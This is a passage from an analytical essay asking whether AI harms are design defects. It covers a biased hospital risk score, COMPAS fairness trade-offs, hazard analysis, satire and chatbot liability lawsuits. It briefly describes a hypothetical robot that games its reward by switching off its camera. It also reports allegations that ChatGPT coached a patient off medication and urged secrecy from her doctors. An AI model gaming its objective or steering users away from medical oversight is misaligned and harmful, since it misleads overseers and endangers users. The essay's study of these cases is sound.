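Other cases fit less well. Redesign can't fix software that judges criminality from a face, so the remedy is not to build it. Raji and colleagues admit that claims of impossibility sometimes rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds. With communication failures, it can be hard to separate design from marketing. The American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition service at its default setting and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with people in a database of police photographs. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence for matches, but it had been promoting the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%. One could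 blame the default, the advertising or the police who never changed the setting.

Chace wants the language of good design to replace the language of ethics, whereas Raji and colleagues treat asking whether a system works as a necessary first step, after which the ethical questions about working systems remain. They considered defining a working system as one that meets the expectations of everybody it affects, but rejected this because it would bring in the broader concerns of AI ethics.

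They selected cases in which the technology had failed, so their collection cannot be used to estimate what proportion of all harm from AI comes from malfunction. The collection also ends before ChatGPT's release, and their remarks about how little language models could do are dated. AI has since become much more capable, but whether a given product does its job is still a relevant question.

The practical argument for this approach is that regulators and companies already know how to deal with faulty products, whatever courts decide about AI in particular. A government department can write performance requirements into its contracts. A developer can borrow the aerospace industry's practice of documenting each way a part might fail, what would happen as a result and how the failure would be detected. Raji and colleagues do not expect companies to police themselves adequately, partly because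 companies rarely publish their internal audits.

Researchers who were looking further ahead had also blamed poor design. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda quoted earlier (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), gives the example of a hypothetical office cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for cleaning quickly. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera. Amodei and colleagues sorted such accidents by where the designers' work went wrong. Designers may give the system the wrong objective, know the right one but find it impractical to check the system against it often, or get the objective right and still fail because the training data are poor or the model is too simple.

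Amodei and colleagues did not apply this analysis to everything Chace had in mind. They supported work on privacy and fairness but treated accidents as a separate class of problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) pairs three of their problems with real cases to look for what such frameworks miss. One well-documented case of bias does fit Amodei and colleagues' first category, in which, they wrote, the wrong objective can lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

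### A worked case: the health-risk score

That case is the health algorithm that referred too few Black patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, October 2019), which covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health, which outsiders almost never get.

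The hospital used the score to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The software automatically flagged anyone above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, their own doctors decided whether the programme would help them.

The software did not use race. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost over the coming year, about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the same score, Black patients were much sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients. The score underestimated their needs because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less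 per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this, including discrimination, lower trust in the health system, and the difficulty poorer patients have getting to a doctor even when insured.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate what that share should have been. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. The paper's abstract reports the 46.5% figure, which is the result of this simulation but is easy to mistake for the performance of a repaired algorithm.

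In a separate experiment to test a repair, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms that differed only in their target, the thing each one learned to predict. They compared the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs that the group accounts for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
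| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, still without using race. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on its own national data, covering almost 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company to predict an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

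This strongly supports the design-defect argument. The designers' choice caused a harm that the researchers could measure, and a different choice removed most of it without anyone having to settle whether the designers were prejudiced.

Whether the score was defective still depends on what it was required to do. The original score worked as a predictor of cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable in one respect, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the whole industry predicted cost. But the score was defective for its stated goal, which was to find the patients with the greatest need. The table also shows a trade-off, because the algorithm that found the most illness captured less of the spending. A hospital that cared only about its budget might prefer the first row, and no calculation could prove that preference wrong.

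For this reason the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth tells organisations to define the problem an algorithm should solve before they measure its bias. Brookings, a US research institute, has published a similar test, in which regulators would ask whether an algorithm predicts its ideal target accurately and equitably. Neither step tells an organisation what its ideal target should be, but a company that has to write the target down cannot present a prediction of cost as a prediction of need.

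### A hazard analysis of the score

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault after hospitals had been using such scores for years. Safety engineers would want to catch it earlier with a hazard analysis, in which they list the losses they want to avoid, the system states that could lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent those states.

Older methods, dating from the 1940s, trace an accident back through a chain of broken parts and human errors. An investigator using them would have found little wrong here, because the software predicted cost accurately and the hospital followed its own rules. In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. She and John Thomas later used this idea to develop System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control.

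In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to software that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use to draw storyboards. They did not analyse the health-risk score, but Obermeyer and colleagues published enough about it to apply the same four steps.

An STPA analysis begins by identifying losses, which include injury and harm to anything else a stakeholder values. Here, a very ill patient could miss care that would have prevented a crisis, Black patients could receive less help than equally ill white patients, and the hospital could spend money on people who gain little from the programme. The analyst also draws a boundary around what the people involved can control. The manufacturer can choose the target and the hospital can choose the cut-offs, but neither can end the wider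 inequality in access to care. Within that boundary, the main hazard is a ranking that places sicker patients below healthier ones.

Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. The manufacturer's developers control the model through its target and data. The model influences the hospital through the score, the hospital's managers set the cut-offs, and doctors decide about patients whose scores fall between them. The feedback to the developers was mostly about money. Even the Society of Actuaries' comprehensive evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms judged them on how well they predicted cost. A diagram would have shown that nobody regularly told the developers how ill the patients at each score were.

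The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are decisions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Taking an action can be unsafe, and so can failing to take it, taking it too early or too late, or continuing it for the wrong length of time. Here, it is unsafe for the model to give a low score to a sick woman who spent little last year because she could not get to a clinic. It is also unsafe for the hospital never to refer her to a doctor for consideration because she falls below the 55th percentile, or for a doctor who does receive her name to leave her out because the score is low.

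The fourth step asks how each of these actions could come about. The developers may have had a wrong picture of the world, in which spending tracks need equally well for everyone. The doctors may have had a wrong picture of the software and taken the score as a measure of illness. The missing feedback would let both mistakes persist. From such scenarios the analyst derives constraints:

- The target must measure health, or the manufacturer must show that its substitute tracks health equally well for each group.
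- Patients with the same score must be about equally ill, whatever their race, and the manufacturer must check this before release and after every retraining.
- Doctors must know what the score predicts, and must be able to nominate patients below the cut-off.

The evidence suggests that a company could not have relied on the last constraint alone and left the doctors to correct the software. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing patients at random from each band of scores, at the same rates, would have given 18.3%, a difference that may be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%.

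A hazard is easier to find when one already knows the answer, so the exercise does not show that an analyst in 2010 would have questioned the target. Rismani and colleagues worked without hindsight on real projects, with help from developers and other experts, and found that the main steps carried over to AI with some changes. They did not measure whether their analyses prevented any harm.

STPA can cover more of the concerns of AI ethics than older safety methods could. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to turn users' ethical concerns into requirements, lists loss of fairness beside loss of assets and reputation. But someone must still decide whose losses to include. If the manufacturer had asked only insurers, its list might have included wasted money and left out the unequal treatment of Black patients. The engineers could then have completed every later step correctly without removing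 that harm.

### How machine learning differs from bridge-building

Chace's comparison assumes that engineers can state what a system must do, inspect its design and predict how it will behave. Machine learning makes each of these harder.

Engineers design a bridge to a specification of the loads it must carry, but AI systems often have no equivalent. Einarsson and colleagues note that an aircraft is clearly safe if it arrives, leaves its passengers unharmed and does not damage the environment. But people could call an AI system safe if it harms nobody, if it does more good than harm, or if it does less harm than whatever it replaced. A hiring program that is biased, but less biased than the managers who used to make the decisions, would fail the first test and pass the last. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health has no single correct measure either, so the chronic conditions they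 use to measure it are also a substitute for what the hospital wants to know.

Bridge engineers have codes that specify how much stress is too much, but the machine learning profession is only beginning to write its own. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* says developers should ask whether a model's target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. Anyone who now builds a health score can therefore foresee the mistake of using cost to stand in for need. But *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, from 2024, reports that there is no agreed numerical method for routinely testing whether deployed health models will give biased results.

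A machine-learning system also gets much of its behaviour from data. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the usual methods of software safety depend on people having explicitly programmed the system's control structure. Nobody at the manufacturer wrote a rule that gave Black patients lower scores. Developers told Rismani and colleagues that they could see and control little of what their models had learned internally. Checking the design documents is therefore not enough, and somebody has to test the outputs against real outcomes. Outsiders can seldom do this because companies keep most of these systems private. In the health case, though, the fault lay in what the system was trained to predict, which people had chosen and could read. Defects that arise inside a large model during training are harder to find and to trace to a decision.

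Conditions also change. Amodei and colleagues warned that a robot trained in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. Raji and colleagues describe a real case, a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of hospitals used. Outside researchers tested it and found its risk estimates poorly calibrated. Chace could reply that monitoring is part of engineering, since bridges also face heavier traffic and rust and are inspected for that reason. But a bridge's designers do not alter its structure every few months. Rismani and colleagues had to add a new kind of scenario to STPA for losses that occur when existing safeguards do not keep up with updates, retraining or wider use.

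The comparison is hardest to apply to general-purpose systems. A bridge has one site and a known function, while a chatbot's users may ask it for a poem, a diagnosis or legal advice, and many of them have a poor idea of what it can do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints Raji and colleagues' classification of failures and applies it to such systems. It attributes the risk to misunderstandings of what the products can do and inadequate guidance on how to use them, and warns that tests before release may miss problems that appear only in realistic settings.

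Developers can still set some requirements for every use, such as that a chatbot must not help anyone make a chemical weapon, but most requirements depend on the task. When Rismani and colleagues analysed image generators, they found that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary because they could not tell which hazards anyone could control. They instead drew the boundary around making and publishing a single storyboard, where people could prevent harm through the wording of the request, the filters and the decision to publish. But the company that makes the generator has to serve every use at once, including those it has not thought of.

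## Which harms remain when the system works as designed?

Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer removed most of the bias from the health-risk score by changing what it predicted. This kind of repair does not work for some harms, because the system already does what its designers required. The requirements may conflict, the system's purpose may be harmful, the harm may fall on people whom no product test would cover, or the people who wrote the requirements may have left out someone who mattered. Defenders of the design-defect argument have a reply in each case.

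### Requirements that conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe held COMPAS to different fairness requirements, so they disagreed about whether it treated Black defendants fairly. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that no adjustment to the program could have satisfied both requirements. She used ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants who received COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014.

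In its reply to ProPublica, Northpointe used predictive parity, a criterion closely related to calibration. A score has predictive parity if people labeled high-risk reoffend at the same rate in every group. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been labeled high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend.

Chouldechova connected the two measures in one equation:

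FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend. Predictive parity means that PPV is the same for both groups.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but get a high-risk label.

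The equation comes from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and a share 1 − FNR of them get a high-risk label. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong high-risk labels by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a court scores two groups of 1,000 people each for their risk of reoffending. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. In both groups, 80% of the people the score flags as high risk will reoffend (a positive predictive value of 0.8), and the score misses 20% of those who will reoffend (a false negative rate of 0.2).

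| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| FPR | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

The high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get it as those in group B.

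Engineers could equalise the false positive rates by labelling more of group B high-risk. If they raised group B's rate to 0.20 and still caught 160 reoffenders, they would wrongly label 160 people instead of 40, and a high-risk label in group B would be right only half the time. If they instead lowered group A's rate to 0.05 and kept the label 80% reliable, they would catch only 100 of group A's 500 reoffenders, and some of the people harmed by the other 400 might ask why. If they leave the score alone, 100 people in group A will still be wrongly labelled. The equation can be used to calculate the errors under each choice, but not to decide who should bear them.

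In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR had been the same for both groups, these base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high-risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a large gap at the higher cut-off they preferred.

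How much the gap matters depends on how officials use the label. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants the longest sentence allowed and low-risk defendants the shortest. If those sentences were twelve months and two months, people who would not have reoffended would serve four months on average in group A and two and a half in group B. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who gets help. In that case, a wrong high-risk label may benefit someone, and the concern is people wrongly labelled low-risk.

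The defender can reply that engineers often balance conflicting requirements. A bridge must be strong, light and affordable, and people don't call it defective merely because it could have been stronger. Better prediction would also shrink the conflict, since a score that never wrongly labelled anyone high-risk would have a false positive rate of zero in both groups. That is true, but nobody can predict crime that well, so a court that uses such a score knows it will wrongly label some people. If avoiding foreseeable harm is a requirement, every possible version of the score is defective, and the label doesn't help anyone choose between versions. If the best available version counts as sound, its remaining harm is not a defect, and somebody has to decide what "best" means. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

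Researchers often treat such choices as optimisation problems. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticises work that plots fairness against accuracy and reports the "cost of fairness". It argues that the mathematics gives this research a special legitimacy. Other fields have struggled with fairness for much longer without claiming to have solved it.

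### Harmful purposes

In *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), Keyes, Hutson and Durbin imagine a company that grinds old people into food. It has run short of volunteers, so its software searches social media and communications data for people with few social connections, picks out those who look over 60 in photographs, and sends drones to collect them. Keyes and colleagues pose as consultants who audit the software for fairness, accountability and transparency, a prominent framework in AI ethics.

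They test it on 900 photographs and find that it selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender, but only 0.7% of non-binary people from Hawaii and the Pacific Islands. The company adds data on 3,000 more people, most of them from groups the software had selected less often. Afterwards every group's rate is between 41.2% and 56.9% and none has fallen, so the software has become fairer by selecting more people.

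The consultants also give each person ten seconds to object before the drone acts. Relatives get 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company supplies another old person at a discount. The drone recites the variables behind its decision, including the number of birthday cards the person received.

Keyes and colleagues aim their satire at AI ethics. Its fictional consultants treat every moral problem as a fault in the data or the procedure, and only at the end admit that someone might object to "making people into sausage" in the first place. They also concede that a critic might accuse them of lending the company scientific approval. People who call their work "ethics" can therefore still fail to ask whether a system should exist, and an engineer who checked only whether the software met its specification would make the same mistake.

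Real software can also do harm when it works as intended. In 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a convincing fake nude, and withdrew it within days of the first press reports. The app gave its customers what they wanted and harmed women who had never agreed to it. Some published research has a similar but milder purpose. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on "benchmarking" AI ethics*, list image-editing tasks that leading computer vision conferences have accepted, such as replacing women's trousers with miniskirts. They argue that the tasks themselves reinforce sexism.

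One way to tell whether a harm comes from a defect is to ask whether it would shrink if the system did its job better. A health score would do less harm if it identified the sickest patients more accurately, but DeepNude would do more harm if its fake nudes were more realistic. Facial recognition can cause both kinds of harm. Greater accuracy would have spared Angela Lipps months in jail, but it would also help a government identify everyone at a protest.

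The defender can say that DeepNude was badly designed, because its maker could foresee harm to the women in the photographs. The second premise of the argument allows this if the requirements include those women's interests. But no redesign could have fixed this fault without defeating the product's purpose, so "badly designed" means only that nobody should have made it. Similarly, an opponent of the death penalty objects to a guillotine because she thinks the state should not execute people, however well the guillotine works. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) reports that humanities scholars want more of this "ethical refusal", which means asking whether people should build some technologies at all.

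### Harms outside the product

An engineer who tests a product learns what it does to the people who use it and the people it is used to judge, but not how the company obtained its data, who lost work when the product succeeded, or how much power the company gained.

Clearview AI built a facial recognition search engine from billions of photographs that it copied from websites without asking the people in them. Canadian privacy commissioners concluded in 2021 that this was illegal. A police officer may still find that the service works well, partly because the company copied so many photographs.

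Harm to workers is a harder case because it grows as the product improves. Power looms ruined Britain's handloom weavers in the nineteenth century because the looms made cheap cloth that was good enough to sell. Translators today lose commissions when software translates accurately.

People who examine one system at a time may not notice concentrated power. Suppose most hospitals in a country buy their diagnostic software from the same company. Each purchase may be sensible, and an inspector would find nothing wrong with any one hospital's copy, but the company can now raise its prices or decide for millions of patients which cases count as worth treating.

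Harding and Kirk-Giannini count such harms as subjects for AI safety, including models trained on artists' work without consent, automation that worsens economic inequality, the private concentration of power and resources, and harm to the workers who process training data. These harms can occur even when every product is well designed, so a reader can accept Chace's name for them, "AI safety", but reject his reason for it.

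The defender can try to bring these harms inside engineering by treating the company's whole process as the thing to design. Chemical engineers already have to deal with a factory's waste as well as its products, and a developer could likewise adopt a requirement to train only on data that people have agreed to share. This answer works well for data but less well for jobs. A company could design its software to help translators instead of replacing them, but a competitor might then sell the replacement. Many people would also deny that the replacement is a harm to prevent, since readers gain from cheap translation. Whether translators are owed retraining, money or nothing is a question of justice that employers and legislators have to settle. The answer works worst for concentrated power, since the company that could fix the problem profits from it.

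### Who sets the requirements?

A well-known example of a harmful structure that worked as designed is a set of some 200 low overpasses on Long Island, New York, which the political theorist Langdon Winner described in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Robert Moses, who ran much of the region's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built over his parkways, landscaped roads for pleasure driving. According to Winner, Moses made them too low for buses so that poor and Black people, who depended on public transport, would have trouble reaching places such as Jones Beach. The bridges carried their loads, so engineers who checked them for strength would have found no fault.

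Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, challenged the story. Winner had taken it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Joerges found that Caro's evidence for the motive consisted of two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other was with a regional planner who had noticed the low bridges decades later, measured one with a yardstick and drawn his own conclusion. Joerges also pointed out that American parkways generally excluded buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have let buses on. People without cars could go by railway or on ordinary roads, although Moses did block a railway branch to Jones Beach.

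Later measurements support part of Winner's account. In *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, Campanella (2017) compared 20 bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other early parkways and found that Moses's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives their average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. In *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, Braverman (2017) reports that Campanella concluded Caro was probably right about the motive. But buses did reach Jones Beach, so the bridges did not keep everyone out.

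Moses's intentions therefore remain uncertain, and Winner's claim that someone deliberately built a social order into concrete depends on them. The design-defect argument has a problem even if Joerges is right. In that case the ordinary standard for parkways already excluded bus passengers, so no individual had to want them kept away. An engineer who followed that standard would have built a road for people with cars, and nobody in the profession would have called it defective.

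Software developers can leave people out in a similar way. Abstraction, which means hiding details that a programmer does not need, makes large programs manageable, but the hidden details may include the circumstances that make a system unjust. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" that result. The definitions below follow *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), with illustrations added.

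| Trap | What the designers fail to do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Model the whole system in which fairness matters | They test a risk score but not what judges do with it |
| Portability | See that a solution for one setting may mislead or harm in another | They take a rule about equal selection rates from hiring and apply it to predictions of crime |
| Formalism | Account for the parts of fairness that mathematics can't express | They equalise error rates but give defendants no way to contest a score |
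| Ripple effect | Anticipate how the technology will change the people and institutions around it | Doctors stop looking for sick patients with low scores |
| Solutionism | Consider that the best solution may not involve technology | They predict who will miss a court date when a reminder or a bus fare might do more good |

Good engineers try to consult everyone affected, but the customer pays them and usually decides whom they consult and whose wishes prevail. This weakens the defender's possible reply that leaving out bus passengers, or defendants who want to contest a score, is simply poor requirements work. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) argues that practitioners need to be able to contest proposed standards in public, and to keep asking why a team is working on one problem and not another. It also finds the traps in AI safety research, which considers ripple effects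 only in a narrow, formal way, so a change of name would not remove them.

### Can a wider meaning of "design" cover these harms?

Each of the defender's replies broadens the meaning of "design" a little, and she can do this openly. She may say that design includes choosing a purpose, finding out who will be affected, obtaining the data, deciding where to release the system and sometimes deciding not to build it. Selbst and colleagues recommend something close to this from within AI ethics. They want designers to focus on a process instead of a finished solution, and to count the people involved as part of the system along with the technology.

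In this broad sense of design, DeepNude's makers designed badly when they chose its purpose, and Clearview did so when it collected its data. Northpointe had to choose between kinds of fairness, but it could have put the choice to the courts and the public before selling its program. The parkway planners should have consulted people who travelled by bus.

Engineers have absorbed moral demands in this way before. Professional standards once allowed architects to put steps at the only entrance to a public building. Disability campaigners fought for years to change that. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 led to detailed accessibility standards, and an architect who ignores them today has designed a faulty building. This history supports Chace, because most architects can now provide access as routine engineering, without a debate about justice. But campaigners first had to win a debate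 about what society owed to disabled people, which engineering calculations could not have settled.

The widened argument therefore includes ethics rather than replacing it. Everyone agrees that a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge, but there is no such agreement about whether a court should equalise false positives or predictive parity, or whether a company should sell software that puts translators out of work. Calling one of these systems "badly designed" is a contested moral judgement that sounds like an engineering measurement. The argument is convincing if the phrase is used narrowly, but it then misses many harms, and a wider use covers them only by moving the ethical questions into the requirements.

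Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, think "misalignment" sounds like a euphemism when a biased automated decision damages someone's job prospects, credit score or criminal record. Calling the same harm a "design defect" could also make it sound milder, or it could make it sound more serious, since a company may find an accusation of faulty work harder to dismiss than one of unethical conduct.

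*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the mulching satire, takes up the idea that designers could avoid moral judgement by asking the affected people what they want and designing to that. Its target is pluralistic alignment, research that tries to make language models reflect the differing values of many communities. The imaginary company now lets each of 32 communities choose its own moral code for deciding whom to mulch. It reports success because it kills the elderly, immigrants, dissidents and others at rates within 0.04 of those their neighbours prefer. The company discards complaints from its survey, replaces them with software-generated answers, and lets anyone opt out for a monthly fee.

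Hong and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not think all alignment work is evil. They claim that treating values as a technical problem is not enough if systems built that way still do harm. A satire cannot show how often this happens, and few real clients are so frank about their aims. But it does show a problem with hoping that consultation will settle everything. Even if a company has accurately measured a community's wish to get rid of its immigrants, someone must be able to say that this wish does not count as a requirement.

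LaCroix and Luccioni would also drop the word "ethics", but for a different reason from Chace's. They argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical, and that talking about "values" makes more sense because people then have to state which values they mean and whose. Stating this would improve a requirements document, and it would have made the disagreement about COMPAS easier to see. But naming whose values a system follows does not justify following them, as the company Hong and colleagues describe illustrates.

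Keeping the word "ethics" does not address these harms either. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) warns against "ethical solutionism", the belief that principles and ethical procedures will solve problems that arise from the structure of society.

Chace could accept that setting requirements involves ethical judgement and still want engineers to make those judgements as part of their job, with no separate field. That seems right for a foreseeable mistake such as the health score's target, because the engineers are the people who can correct it. It is much less convincing when the employer has chosen the harmful purpose. An engineer who improved the mulching company's software every day would be doing her job well. To stop the company, she would need a reason to refuse the job, or someone outside with the power to shut it down.

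## Do courts and legislators treat harms from AI as design defects?

Courts can make a company pay people injured by its products, though they rarely shut the company down. American judges have used the term "design defect" for decades. Such claims fall under product liability law, much of which is strict, meaning the injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.

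A product can be defective because the factory made one copy badly, because its maker gave too little warning of a danger, or because of its design, in which case every copy has the same fault. Claims about AI mostly concern design and warnings, since every user of an app gets much the same software.

### When is a design defective?

American courts use two main tests for design defects, and states differ over which they prefer. The consumer-expectations test comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law published in 1965 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under this test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the claimant does not have to describe a better design. Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed the test in 2015.

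The test works best where people have settled expectations. The companion app Character.AI carried an age rating of 12 and over until August 2024, so a parent could fairly expect it not to hold sexual conversations with a child. It is much harder to say how an ordinary person would expect a chatbot to behave after a user has confided in it every night for months.

Courts use the risk-utility test to decide whether the maker should have chosen a different design. Under the best-known version, section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This is close to the engineering form of the argument, and it includes the word "foreseeable", which Chace dropped. California, where most of the chatbot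 cases are, allows either test. Once a claimant there shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company offers ten million people a chatbot with no crisis safeguard. Each year the chatbot contributes to four deaths and 40 serious injuries from self-harm that would not otherwise have happened. If a death is valued at $12 million, not far from the figures US agencies use to evaluate safety rules, and an injury at $200,000, the yearly harm comes to $56 million.

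The injured person's lawyer proposes a safeguard that detects signs of suicidal intent, stops any role-play, gives a crisis line number and alerts trained staff. The company replies that a design this cautious would lead to a ban on all conversation about feelings. The table compares both designs with the original.

| Invented figures, per year | Crisis safeguard | Ban on all talk about feelings |
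|---|---|---|
| Share of the harm prevented | 50% | 60% |
| Value of the harm prevented | $28 million | $33.6 million |
| Cost to the company | $6 million | $2 million |
| Lost usefulness to other users | $2 million | $60 million |
| Total cost | $8 million | $62 million |

The safeguard prevents harm worth three and a half times what it costs, so a chatbot without it is defective. The safeguard would still be worth having if it prevented only a seventh of the harm instead of half. The ban costs the company less than the safeguard does, but its total cost exceeds its savings only because the total includes the comfort that lonely people would lose.

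Juries do not usually work through a table like this. The 50% would be the hardest number to find, because companies hold the records that would show how often a safeguard works. An average also doesn't settle an individual case, because the family still has to show that the safeguard would probably have helped the person who died.

A lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, shows how lawyers look for an alternative design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but they give the guidance on medical advice lower authority. The parents' lawyers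 cite this difference to argue that the defendants "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed."

That is good evidence that a hard limit was technically possible. Whether it was reasonable also depends on the people it would disadvantage, and OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not answered them in court at the time of the report.

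### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major American ruling on whether a chatbot app is a product came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, who began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He grew attached to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and friends, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service, to which strict product liability does not apply.

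In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) refused to dismiss most of the claims. Judge Anne Conway began with the many earlier cases in which courts had declined to treat ideas and words as products. In one, a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the harm came from the game's ideas. But a Florida court had found that the Lyft app was a product in a case where a pedestrian's lawyers argued that it had distracted a driver.

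Conway divided Garcia's complaints in the same way. Some were about content, such as the sexual conversations and what the characters said about suicide. Others were about the app's design. Garcia complained that it did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and used characters that imitated human habits such as hesitating and typing. Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

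The line between design and content is difficult to draw for a language model. A character's "uhm" is a design feature and its reply about suicide is content, yet one trained model produces both. Adding a crisis safeguard would change the design to change what the chatbot says. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. That reasoning allowed the claims to proceed, but a trial court would still have to separate design from content.

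She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker. Under Florida law, the maker of a part can be responsible for the finished product if it was substantially involved in integrating the part and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google contributed the underlying technology and the computing services the app needed to run. If other courts agree, a company that supplies a model may be responsible for defects in an app someone else builds, though not merely for supplying the model.

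None of this established that the app was defective, because at that stage a judge has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true. The case never reached trial because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle it, along with four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported that the terms were not available. By then Character.AI had announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. An engineer would recommend that kind of redesign, and the lawsuits probably contributed to it, though public criticism was also growing.

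*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, October 2026) reported that Character.AI was bankrupt after the lawsuits and significant trouble with revenue. People injured by a bankrupt company's product often recover little, even when their claims are strong.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

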